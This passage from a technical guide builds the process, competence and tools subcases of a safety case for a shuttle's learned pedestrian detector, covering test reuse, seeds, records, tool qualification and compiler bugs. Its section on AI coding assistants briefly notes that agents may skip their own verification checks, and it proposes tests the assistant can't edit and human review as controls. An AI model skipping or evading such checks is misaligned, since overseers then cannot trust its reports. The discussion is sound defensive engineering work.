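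The competence and process subcase can adapt the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013). An independent safety assessor judges whether a system is safe and takes no part in designing or operating it. The framework divides competence into technical skills, behaviour and knowledge of the field. It also describes three levels of competence. A supervised practitioner works under someone else, a practitioner works alone, and an expert can handle new situations and knows how systems have failed. Buyers of assessment services should check competence more rigorously when a failure would do more harm or when the design is new.

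The ISA Working Group accepts project histories, courses with exams, qualifications, reviewed papers and work on standards as evidence of competence. It considers training a useful sign but not enough on its own. For most roles on the shuttle project, the team can also test people directly on the task, as the table shows.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Derive the miss rate from the hazard, and notice when an average hides a group at greater risk | Earlier safety cases with the reviewers' comments; the defeaters this person found for the detector |
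| Data scientist | Keep training and test data apart, recognise overfitting, and judge how much results vary between runs | Records of earlier projects; a trial in which the person looks for errors planted in a training program |
| Labeller | Find partly hidden people in video and apply the written rules | Results on clips of volunteers whose positions the team knows |
| Tester | Follow the test plan without changing it, and keep the footage away from the developers | A rehearsal with a deliberately weakened detector whose misses the team has already counted |
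| Independent assessor | Judge arguments about both safety and machine learning, and resist pressure | Earlier assessments; a written comparison with the competency framework |

The safety engineer needs some knowledge of machine learning. The National Academies observe that learned components tend to make more mistakes in less common situations. An engineer who doesn't know this might accept a low average miss rate without asking how often the detector misses wheelchair users. A data scientist needs to know enough about safety to see that a detector with a better mean average precision can still be more dangerous. When a data scientist uses an AI assistant to write training code, the tools subcase covers trust in the assistant, but the data scientist still has to be able to review the code.

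A labeller's skill is the easiest competence to measure. If a labeller finds the volunteer in all of 299 varied clips, the team has 95% confidence that the labeller overlooks at most 1 in 100 people in such clips. The data subcase allows at most 1 omission in 600, so the team must also check the finished labels. It can use the test to decide who may start work, and repeat it to catch tired or careless labellers.

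The ISA Working Group extends its requirements to subcontractors who carry out assessments. The shuttle team should do the same with its labelling company, because the company's certificate doesn't show whether the five people who labelled the test footage were competent. Several assessors may also combine their skills, provided the team as a whole is competent. This helps with a learned detector, since few people are experts in both safety cases and neural networks. But the two kinds of expert have to review the argument together, or each may assume the other has checked the inference from the test results to performance on the route.

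### From the data split to the trained network

Bloomfield and colleagues name three sources of doubt about a training process: overtraining, a poor balance between training and validation data, and a lack of diversity in ensembles (groups of networks whose outputs the software combines). The shuttle has a single network, so its team can record that the doubt about ensembles doesn't apply and address the other two.

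Overtraining, or overfitting, means that a network has learned details of its training footage that do not help with new footage. Suppose that after 40 passes through the training footage, the detector misses 0.5% of people in that footage and 0.9% in the validation set, the part of the development data that the team uses to compare versions. After 100 passes, it misses only 0.1% in the training footage but 1.4% in the validation set, so the extra training has made it worse at detecting people in new footage. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a specific stage in the test process to check for overtraining. The team could write a rule beforehand, such as "stop when the validation miss rate has not improved for ten passes", and keep the miss-rate curves from every run as evidence that the data scientists followed it.

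The balance between training and validation data matters because developers can't tell good versions from bad ones with a small validation set. With only 200 validation encounters, a detector that misses 1 person in 200 has a 37% chance of missing nobody. It would then look at least as good as a detector that misses 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest written guidelines for dividing the data and a technical argument for the balance. A calculation like this could be part of that argument.

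A written rule is only useful if people follow it. Osborne (2024), in *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, distinguishes practice "as desired" (what leads to the best safety outcomes), "as required" (what the written process describes) and "as observed" (what engineers do). Any of these may differ from the others. Osborne argues that decades of attempts to improve software safety seem to have been largely ineffective, perhaps because they did not address the real causes of poor practice.

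The development plan in the weak subcase describes only required practice. To learn about observed practice, the independent assessor can choose some training runs at random and compare their records with the process. Suppose the data scientists made 64 runs and departed from the process in 16 of them. A random sample of ten runs would have a 96% chance of including at least one of these. The assessor should also interview the data scientists, since people often have a good reason for ignoring a rule, and the reason may show that the process is inadequate.

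### Using the final test once

A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the final test in a single attempt. But if the team tries 20 versions, all exactly at the limit, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real versions of one detector tend to miss the same people, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

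The developers can also learn from a failed test. If they see that the detector missed a man behind a hedge, they may add similar footage to the training set until it finds him. The detector may then pass the test without improving much on the rest of the route.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence that reuse sometimes does less harm than this reasoning suggests. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public image collections whose test images researchers had reused for years. They followed the original procedures closely and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, by an even larger margin. If researchers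 had merely fitted their models to the old test images, the newer models' lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore suggest that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been reused.

The shuttle team should take little comfort from this result. Models tested on those collections made hundreds or thousands of errors, so luck had little effect on their ranking. In the shuttle's test, a detector at the limit would miss three people on average, so it could miss none by chance. The fall in accuracy is also concerning because it followed a careful attempt to collect the same kind of images again.

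The simplest rule is to run the final test once, on one version of the detector. If that version fails, the team films new encounters before the next attempt. New footage prevents the developers from tuning the detector to the test, but another attempt still adds a chance of passing by luck. A team that wants two attempts should therefore plan for both from the start, with at most a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass in each. Each attempt then requires 3,688 encounters without a miss, instead of the 2,995 required when only one attempt is planned.

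The team can show that it followed the rule by giving the footage to a tester who has no part in development, storing it where the developers can't open it, and logging every access. The log should include attempts that failed or crashed, because an assessor who sees only the successful test report can't tell how many attempts came before it.

### Random seeds and experiment records

Training a network usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds and otherwise identical settings. The accuracy ranged from about 89.0% to 90.8%. Most results were close to the average, but anyone who tried enough seeds could find an unusually good one.

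Suppose the shuttle team trains with 50 seeds and reports only the best validation result. Part of that result is luck, so the detector will probably do worse on new footage. This weakens the prior confidence in the detector, but the final test is still valid because it measures the chosen network on footage that played no part in the choice. The team should report the results for all the seeds it tried. If four out of five seeds gave a poor detector, the process is fragile even if the chosen detector passes, and the team can't expect the same quality when it retrains after release.

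Records make it possible to check all this later. CASS (2024), a checklist for assessing software against IEC 61508, requires developers to keep requirements, source code, test plans, test results and tools under configuration control. This means that each item has an identified version and that nobody can change it without authorisation and a record. For the detector, the team needs to add several items:

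- the list of videos in the training, validation and test sets
- the version of the labels
- the settings and seed of every training run, including abandoned runs
- the file of trained weights, with a digital fingerprint
- the reason for choosing this network over the others

CASS also expects developers to be able to rebuild earlier versions of their software. This is harder with a trained network, because the same code, data and seed may not produce exactly the same weights. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences can grow during training. The team should keep the original weights file, and repeat the training to check whether the new network performs about as well as the original.

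According to the checklist, many versions of one requirement, with the changes concentrated in one place, are a sign that the developers had trouble with it and a reason for the assessor to investigate further. If the shuttle's definition of a miss changed six times in the month before the test, the assessor should find out whether each change came from an analysis of the hazard or from a disappointing result.

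Reviews need records as well. CASS calls for evidence of which version the reviewers examined. When software developers write their own safety requirements, it also calls for a review by suitable colleagues. The validation plan must name the people who will do the work and state their competence. For the shuttle, someone who did not write the training program should review it and the data split before the long training runs begin, while errors are still easy to correct. The independent assessor should agree to the test plan before the test.

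### How far a good process supports a low miss rate

Safety standards often give process evidence a much larger role than it has in the shuttle's case. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates, and requires a more rigorous software process at each higher level. At level 2, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. Suppliers rarely have enough test hours to demonstrate such a rate for software, so they show that they followed the prescribed process.

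In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) argue that a "large inductive gap" separates this kind of evidence from a low failure rate. (In an inductive argument, the evidence makes the conclusion probable but not certain.) They accept that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate only rates between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000, while the most critical aircraft software must fail less than once in a billion hours. They cite an estimate that confirming such a rate would take 114,155 years of testing.

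Habli and colleagues object that the standards replace a measured failure rate with confidence gained from following a process, without justifying the substitution. A failure rate describes how often the product fails, while compliance with a process affects how confident people can be in what they know about the product. DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, stated that its software levels do not imply failure rates. Habli and colleagues also quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who wrote that good development processes do not necessarily achieve the intended integrity level. John McDermid of York found that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with fewer failures, although he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

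The shuttle illustrates the gap. If it runs for 10 hours and meets 200 people a day, a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000, the highest rate allowed, will miss someone about every 50 hours. That is 20,000 times the rate of dangerous failures that level 2 permits. Not every miss is dangerous, because the vehicle has other protection. But the developers could follow a level 2 process perfectly when writing the training program and still produce this detector, because its errors come from what it learned and not from mistakes in the code.

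Habli and colleagues keep process evidence by attaching process arguments to the items of evidence used in a central argument about the product. In their example, a test report supports a claim about missile software. A separate argument gives the reasons to trust the report: the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, their tests covered all the safety requirements and ran on the final code and hardware, and others could trace each test to a requirement. The amount of rigour depends on how much confidence in the report the product argument requires. The shuttle's safety case has the same arrangement.

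Some evidence also suggests that better processes lead to better products. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, examined 30 products from one large company and found that products from more mature processes, as measured on a standard scale, had higher quality. Because this is an association within a single company that wrote ordinary software, the shuttle team can't use it to estimate how much a better process lowers the miss rate of a learned detector. It is still a reason to give process evidence some weight before the test.

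A calculation shows how much that weight matters. Suppose the detector is either good, with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, or bad, with a miss rate of 1 in 500. Strong process evidence might raise the team's prior confidence that it is good from 50% to 90%. The table shows the probability, after a test with no misses, that the detector is bad.

| Encounters without a miss | Prior confidence 50% | Prior confidence 90% |
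|---|---|---|
| 300 | 36% | 6% |
| 2,995 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Process evidence makes a large difference to confidence in the detector after a short test, but after the full test the detector is very probably good either way. Process evidence about training is therefore most valuable where there are few test cases. For example, the whole test may include only 30 wheelchair users along the route.

The table assumes that the test is sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developers trained on the test footage, and that any detector would then have passed. With a prior confidence of 50%, the probability of a bad detector after the full test rises from 0.3% to about 6.5%. More encounters from the same footage would hardly reduce this probability, but a reliable log showing that the developers had no access to the footage would. If time is short, the team should gather evidence that the test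 was uncontaminated before it describes how well it chose the learning rate.

### Process standards for machine learning in late 2026

A team that wants to follow an established process for machine learning has few finished standards to choose from. In aviation, the main effort is a joint document by SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, and the committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The group plans to publish supporting information and notes on use cases in June 2027.

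*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA, the European aviation regulator, is moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is more general and has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI in safety functions, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project page, states that engineers should use part 1 with existing functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification appears, readers can use ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on the same subject.

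ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles*, in December 2024. It covers only vehicles in series production, so it would not apply to a single shuttle that a university converts, though the university could still choose to follow it.

A planned international standard for AI safety in vehicles may bring numerical limits into this field. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that China is starting work on the standard, with Chinese and American project leaders. One of the researchers involved gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. A detector at the shuttle's limit would miss about 200 people in that time, so the vehicle's other protection would have to prevent nearly all of these misses from becoming failures.

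The shuttle team shouldn't wait for the drafts or copy their structure, since the drafts may change. It can write its own claims now and later show in a conformance argument how they meet whichever standard the customer requires.

### The weak subcase rewritten

The stronger version starts from the two purposes of the subcase and supports every claim with evidence about this detector. The dates and numbers are illustrative.

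- Claim 1: the people and process behind the detector are good enough to justify trust in its final test and some prior confidence in its performance.
  - Argument: divide the claim by purpose.
  - Side claim: the logs of footage access and training runs are complete.
  - Claim 2: the team carried out the final test as planned, without influence from the developers.
    - Claim 3: the team fixed the plan in advance. Evidence: the plan of 3 March, with the assessor's signature, and the log of the test on 20 May.
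    - Claim 4: nobody used the test footage to train, tune or choose the detector. Evidence: the access log and a search for test frames among the training files.
    - Claim 5: one version of the detector took the test once. Evidence: the log of every run of the test software.
    - Claim 6: the labellers and testers were competent, and the testers were independent of the developers. Evidence: the labellers' results on the volunteer clips, the testers' rehearsal and the list of project roles.
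  - Claim 7: the training process was likely to produce a good detector.
    - Claim 8: the process has adequate rules for splitting data, stopping the training and choosing a network. Evidence: the process description and an independent review.
    - Claim 9: competent data scientists followed the process. Evidence: their trial results, the records of all 64 runs and the assessor's check of ten.
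    - Claim 10: each step produced the result that the process required. Evidence: the check of the split, the training curves, the results for five seeds and the fingerprint of the chosen network.

The degree certificates can serve as minor evidence for claim 9. The quality management certificate belongs in the conformance argument, if a customer asks for it. The development plan is now the process description under claim 8 and is no longer needed as evidence that anyone followed it.

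The rewritten subcase also gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. Suppose the access log shows that a data scientist opened three test videos in April to check the camera's brightness. In the weak version, nobody would have recorded this and it would not have contradicted any of the four documents, but in the strong version it is a defeater for claim 4. If the assessor finds it before the test, the team can remove all the footage from those three days and film replacements. If the assessor finds it afterwards, the team must find out whether the videos influenced the detector, and if it can't, it needs a new test.

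## Writing the tools subcase

The log of the final test records who ran it, when, and on which version of the detector, but it doesn't show that the test software counted the misses correctly. If that software had an error, competent testers could follow the plan exactly and still report the wrong miss rate.

Bloomfield and colleagues leave the tools subcase unwritten and refer readers to work that applies static analysis (automatic checking of source code) and formal methods to machine-learning libraries. They suggest validating the test approach and auditing the tests to guard against flawed test equipment. The shuttle team can adapt the more detailed methods that engineers of ordinary safety software use to judge their compilers and test programs.

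### What could go wrong in each tool

Labellers draw boxes on the video in an annotation tool. A training framework, such as PyTorch, then adjusts the network's weights, using numerical libraries that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. A converter and a compiler turn the trained network into a program for the shuttle's small computer, and the test harness replays the footage and counts the misses. For each tool, the team should ask whether it can put a fault into the detector or hide one, and what would reveal the error.

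| Tool | How it could put a fault into the detector | How it could hide a fault | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation tool | It saves the training boxes one frame late | It loses a box from the test labels | Clips of volunteers whose positions the team recorded |
| Training framework | It calculates the wrong change to the weights | It can't, if other software runs the test | The final test |
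| Numerical libraries | They give wrong sums for some image sizes | The test computer has a correct version and the shuttle a faulty one | The final test, on the shuttle's own computer |
| Graphics processor | A bad memory cell corrupts some weights | The same processor runs the test and corrupts the results | A repeat on another processor |
| Converter and compiler | They replace an operation with one that is not equivalent | They can't, because they do not take part in scoring | The final test, on the shuttle's own computer |
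| Test harness | It can't, because it runs after training | It counts a late report as a success | Nothing, unless the team checks the harness itself |

The team's own list should be longer, because a ten-line script can do as much harm as a framework. For example, some programs store an image's colours in the order red, green, blue, and others use blue, green, red. If the training script used one order and the shuttle's camera software used the other, the detector would receive images in which people's faces looked blue. A test that loaded its images with the training script would not reveal the mismatch.

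### How ISO 26262 grades a tool

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 combines two judgements about each use of a tool, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* summarises. The first is tool impact. A tool gets TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. The other judgement is tool error detection, meaning how confident the team is that it will prevent or detect the malfunction and the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. Together they determine the tool confidence level:

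| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means lower confidence in the tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the team has to qualify the tool by documenting evidence that it is fit for a particular use. ISO 26262 offers four methods: drawing on experience from earlier use, evaluating the supplier's development process, validating the tool by testing, and developing the tool to a safety standard. It favours the last two for the most critical functions.

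Error detection includes everything the team does after the tool has run, so the grade depends on the whole process as well as on the tool. Four of the shuttle's tools might get these grades:

| Tool and use | Impact | Detection | Level | Reason for the detection grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework, for training | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | The final test measures the harm that wrong weights do |
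| Converter and compiler | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | The final test uses the converted network on the shuttle's computer |
| Annotation tool, for test labels | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | The volunteer clips reveal many errors, but may not exercise every function of the tool |
| Test harness | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | No later step checks the number of misses |

Both TD1 grades depend on how the team tests the network. The training framework deserves TD1 only if the team also runs the separate tests for small groups, because a framework fault that affected only the recognition of wheelchair users might barely change the average miss rate. If the team ran the final test on the developers' computer, the converter and compiler would fall to TD3, and therefore TCL3, because nobody would have tested the converted network before it carried passengers.

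With these grades, the team can spend most of its effort on the test harness, which may be a few hundred lines of its own code, and doesn't have to qualify a third-party framework thousands of times larger.

### Aviation's levels and the classes of IEC 61508

Aviation engineers grade tools under DO-178C and qualify them under a companion document, DO-330. Rapita Systems explains that a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to meet a DO-178C objective and does not verify its output. The required level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on how the tool could fail and how critical the aircraft software is. For the most critical software, a tool that could insert an error needs TQL-1, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team also relies on it to drop or reduce other checks.

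Under ISO 26262, both dangers fall in TI2, and the function's criticality affects only the team's choice of qualification methods. The numbering also runs in the opposite direction, since TQL-1 is the most demanding level in aviation and TCL1 is the least demanding in cars.

Aviation's order suits ordinary software, where code reviews and other tests can still catch a fault that one test tool misses. It would suit the detector poorly, because nobody can review the weights of a neural network and nearly all the evidence for the miss rate depends on the test harness. Giving the harness the lightest level would therefore be too lenient. DO-330 allows a stricter choice because, as AdaCore points out, it is independent of any one industry, and each industry may define its own criteria for choosing a level.

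IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool produces nothing that can end up in the running software, a T2 tool supports testing or verification, and a T3 tool produces output that contributes to the running software. The shuttle's harness would be T2, and its framework and compiler would be T3. Under CASS, developers should assess how T2 and T3 tools could fail, and respond by avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions they use, checking the output or using diverse tools. For T3 tools, they should also have evidence that each tool conforms to its specification or documentation, with validation records. The shuttle team should keep validation records for the harness too, even though it is only T2.

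### The subcase in outline

The claims follow from the grades, and they serve the same two purposes as those in the other supporting subcases:

- Claim 1: faults in the tools have not made the final test result wrong, and have probably not made the detector worse.
  - Argument: divide the claim by what the tools do.
  - Side claim: the list of tools includes every program that handled the footage, the labels, the network or the results.
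  - Claim 2: the tools behind the test result recorded it correctly.
    - Claim 3: the test harness applies the definition of a miss correctly. Evidence: the validation record and the results of a second scoring program.
    - Claim 4: the annotation tool stores what the labellers draw. Evidence: the volunteer clips.
  - Claim 5: the network that passed the final test is the one on the shuttle. Evidence: the digital fingerprint of the compiled file and the record of the computer that ran the test.
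  - Claim 6: the training framework, converter and compiler probably introduced no serious fault. Evidence: the output comparisons, the fixed versions and a review of known bugs.

Claims 2 and 5 support trust in the final test. Claim 6 adds to prior confidence and matters for rare conditions that the final test hardly covers.

### How often frameworks and compilers give wrong results

The dangerous compiler faults let the program run but give wrong answers, which can mislead people about the miss rate. A fault that crashes the program only delays the project. Researchers look for both kinds by generating many small networks and comparing the compiled versions with a reference. *NNSmith* (2022) describes such a search in three widely used compilers and runtimes, and *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) and *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known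 Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) report later searches.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied faults that users had reported. In the year to April 2025, PyTorch's developers gave 296 reports high priority. Of these, 138 concerned the framework's own compiler, torch.compile, and 57 of the 138 described wrong outputs with no crash or warning.

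| Source | Faults | Faults with wrong results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NNSmith* | 72 | 17 | 24% |
| Earlier study that Li and colleagues cite | 575 | 151 | 26% |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | 42 | 6 | 14% |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Li and colleagues, high-priority reports on torch.compile | 138 | 57 | 41% |

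The shares vary partly because people searched in different ways, and none of them is the probability that a fault affects a particular network. But wrong results are common enough that a team can't treat a successful compilation as evidence of a correct one. The team also can't rely on someone else having searched the compiler for bugs. Li and colleagues tried five leading test techniques on a set of known silent faults in torch.compile, and together the techniques detected only 33.8% of them.

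Even Google, with its enormous resources, has this problem. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests XLA, the compiler for its own AI chips. The regular test suite has nearly 200,000 test cases, and one pass takes well over a million executions. A further search, using generated programs and real workloads, still led to the repair of over 142 faults. Most of these silently gave wrong results, though Google had aimed part of the search at such faults.

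In one of these cases, a compiler update merged two operations, and the merged version overwrote partial sums instead of adding to them. A customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. Google's daily tests had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but engineers hadn't finished fixing it. Another fault made a customer's search system silently lose about 30% of its top-ranked results.

XLA also degraded a model in public use. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed code to improve how its Claude models choose the next piece of text. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, explains that this change triggered a latent bug in the compiler. The bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two other faults overlapped with it,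 and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

The compiler already had the bug when Anthropic changed its own code, so keeping the same compiler version would not have prevented the problem. The shuttle team should therefore repeat its checks after changing either the compiler or the program it compiles.

### Why frameworks resist qualification

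None of the four qualification methods in ISO 26262 suits a framework like PyTorch. Its developers did not follow a safety standard, and its hundreds of contributors work in different ways, so there is no single development process to evaluate. Many people have used the framework, but earlier use counts only for the same version in a similar use, and a new version appears every few months. The fourth method is validation by testing, but Google found that even a very large test suite can miss a lot, because there are too many combinations of operations, image sizes, number formats and processors to test them all.

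CASS expects developers to qualify every new version of a tool. They may reuse evidence from the previous version if the new one is unlikely to contain new faults, but the checklist warns against assuming this for complex tools such as compilers. A team that qualified one version of a framework would have to repeat the work within months or go without the fixes in later versions.

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has one part on confidence in AI development frameworks and another on the tools that support the rest of the safety lifecycle. This separation is sensible because a team can validate its own test harness much more thoroughly than it can validate PyTorch.

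In practice, the team leaves the framework unqualified and makes its errors easier to detect:

- **Fixed versions.** The team records the exact version of the framework, libraries, compiler and graphics driver, and turns off automatic updates. It also reads the list of known bugs for those versions and checks whether the detector uses any of the affected operations. The competence and process subcase covers control of these records.
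- **Fixed settings.** Compilers can make a program faster by rearranging it, which is called optimisation. CASS treats any change in optimisation as a significant modification of the software.
- **Diverse tools.** The team loads the same weights into a second framework and compares the results. The two frameworks may call the same library from the maker of the graphics processor, so one of them should run on an ordinary processor.
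- **An old program in a new compiler.** CASS suggests rebuilding an earlier version of the product with the new compiler and repeating its tests. The shuttle team can do this with a detector whose misses it has already counted.
- **Tests on target hardware.** The final test runs on the shuttle's own computer, with the same compiled file that will carry passengers.

### Comparing outputs before and after conversion

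Before the final test, the team can run the original network and the converted one on the same images and compare their outputs. Few of the numbers will match exactly, because of rounding and the less precise weights, so the team should define a difference by its effect on the driving software. For the shuttle, an output counts as different if a person appears or disappears, or if the reported distance changes by more than 20 centimetres.

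The number of comparisons follows from the same calculation as the length of the final test. If the conversion altered exactly 1 in 10,000 outputs, *n* random comparisons would all agree with a probability of 0.9999ⁿ. The team wants this to be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8

If 29,956 random comparisons show no difference, we can be 95% confident that the conversion alters at most 1 in 10,000 outputs. This is ten times as many trials as the final test needs, but nobody has to label the images, because the original network supplies the expected answer. If one comparison takes a tenth of a second, the whole set takes 50 minutes.

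As in the final test, consecutive frames are not independent, so the team should draw frames at random from months of footage, preferably footage not used for training. The detector tends to give very high confidence scores to people it has trained on, so a small numerical error is less likely to change whether it reports them.

The share of encounters affected can also be higher than the share of frames changed. Each encounter lasts 14 frames, so if 1 frame in 10,000 changed, up to 14 encounters in 10,000 could contain a changed frame, and the detector is allowed to miss only 10 in 10,000. Most of the changes would do no harm, because the detector has several chances to find a person in three frames in a row, but the comparison doesn't prove this. To carry over a test result from the developers' computer, the team would have to compare 29,956 whole encounters, which would take 150 days to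 film. The shortest final test on the shuttle's computer needs 15 days of filming, and its result applies to that computer directly. Comparing frames is therefore best used as a quick check to find conversion faults early.

Random frames can also miss a fault with a rare trigger. A fault that affects 1 output in 100,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 29,956 comparisons. In an example from Cano and colleagues, a program that wrote a value to position 5 of a list also changed position 261, because the compiler had stored the positions in a number format too small to hold 261. A similar fault in the detector might appear only when an image produced several hundred candidate boxes, as an image of a large crowd would. The team should add images of crowds, darkness and direct sun to the random sample and report the results for those images separately.

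The converted network should run without a break during the comparison for at least as long as the shuttle does in a day, because some compiler errors appear only over successive runs. Li and colleagues describe a program that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in six successive runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated version of the calculation. A comparison that restarted the program for every image would miss this error.

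It should also be the exact file that the team will install. Cano and colleagues found that adding instructions to inspect intermediate values often makes a compiler fault disappear, because the compiler then arranges the calculation differently, so a debugging version may work even when the installed version does not.

Agreement between the two networks shows only that the conversion changed little. If the original framework performs an operation wrongly and the converter copies the error, the outputs will still match. The second framework might reveal that error, and the final test would show its effect on the miss rate.

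### Validating the test harness

The harness has the worst grade of the four tools, but it is small enough to test thoroughly. The safety engineer who defined a miss can write artificial encounters with known answers, such as these:

- The third report in a row comes at 7.1 metres. The harness should count a success.
- The third report in a row comes at 6.9 metres. The harness should count a miss.
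- The detector finds the person in two frames, loses the person in one, and finds the person in two more before the 7-metre mark. The harness should count a miss.
- Two people approach together and the detector reports only one. The harness should count one miss if each person is a separate encounter. If the test plan counts a group as one encounter, the plan has to say which answer is right.
- The detector crashes and produces no output. The harness should count a miss, not leave the encounter out.
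- The video file lacks ten frames. The harness should stop with an error.

Next, the team can delete the detector's reports for 40 encounters chosen at random from those in which it found the person. The number of misses should rise by exactly 40. This also tests parts of the harness that the artificial encounters might bypass, such as the step that reads the real video files.

Finally, a second person can write another scoring program from the written definition without looking at the first one. If the two programs score any encounter differently, at least one is wrong or the definition is ambiguous. Both programmers could still misread the definition in the same way and get matching scores, so the person who wrote the definition should supply the artificial encounters.

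CASS lists what a validation record for a T3 tool should contain: the dates, the version of the tool and its manual, the functions under test, the test cases and every result, including failures. The same list works for the harness. CASS also advises developers to choose test cases that reflect how they will use the tool. With this record, an assessor can check in an hour whether anyone tested the 7-metre mark.

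### AI assistants that write code or labels

ISO/PAS 8800 offers little help with AI-based tools. Its scope statement says that it gives no "specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods". ISO lists the specification as due for revision, so this may change.

The ISO 26262 questions still apply to a coding assistant that writes the shuttle's training program. The assistant can introduce a fault into the detector, so its impact is TI2. The final test measures the effect of its errors, as it does for the framework, and a data scientist also reviews the code. If an assistant writes the test harness, no later test detects its errors, so the harness needs full validation, whoever wrote it. The team should not use the same assistant to write both scoring programs, because both might then contain the same misreading of the definition.

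Unlike a compiler, which the team has to trust again at every build, a coding assistant produces ordinary files that people can review, test and keep unchanged, so it doesn't matter if the supplier later replaces the assistant. Under the aviation rule, a tool whose output the team verifies needs no qualification. That reasoning fails if a second AI system reviews the code and nobody checks its conclusions, because the second system has then replaced a verification step.

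Proposals from 2025 and 2026 also focus on the output. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, combine a language model with static checks, tests and simulation to develop an adaptive cruise control. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an automotive software assistant with a separate verification tool that the developer can start directly. Most coding agents decide when to check their work, and the paper argues that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". To prevent skipped checks, the shuttle team can have its version-control system run the tests on every change, with settings that the assistant can't edit.

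Google's work on XLA is the most detailed example of such controls in use. Its AI agents search for compiler faults and draft repairs. Each repair must be small and include a test that fails without the repair and passes with it. Other agents then check the repair for errors, and a human maintainer must approve it. Cano and colleagues report that, with clear specifications and human review, current models rarely make simple slips such as counting one position too far, and fail mainly on assumptions that nobody wrote down.

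The shuttle's harness depends on assumptions of this kind. The 7 metres might be measured from the camera or from the front bumper. If the camera sits half a metre behind the bumper, some late reports will count as successes under one measurement but not the other. A colleague who has worked on the vehicle may know which is right, but an assistant will have this information only if the team puts it in the specification.

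These controls make wrong code less likely to remain, but they do not measure how often an assistant makes mistakes. Kirchner and Knoll test their method on one driving function, which is too little evidence to estimate an error rate. The safety case should therefore claim that the team checked this code, and cite the reviews and tests as evidence. A claim that the assistant is reliable would be much harder to support.

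Labels need more caution than code, because nobody will check tens of thousands of boxes as carefully as a few hundred lines. An annotation assistant that suggests boxes can both insert and hide errors. It is also a neural network, probably trained on images similar to the detector's, so both may miss the same people, which would affect the miss rate as described in the data subcase. The team can accept suggestions for the training footage and check a random sample. For the test footage, the labellers should finish their own search before seeing any suggestions, then use them only to add people they missed.

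## Joining the parts so that doubt reaches the safety claim

The shuttle's safety case now has a one-page performance argument and three supporting subcases. If a reviewer finds that the labellers skipped part of the dusk footage, the team has to revise both the data subcase and the performance argument, which states the miss rate. The performance argument therefore needs a link to the exact claim in doubt, and the team needs a rule for how far that doubt weakens the claim about the miss rate.

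### Citing a subcase through a side claim

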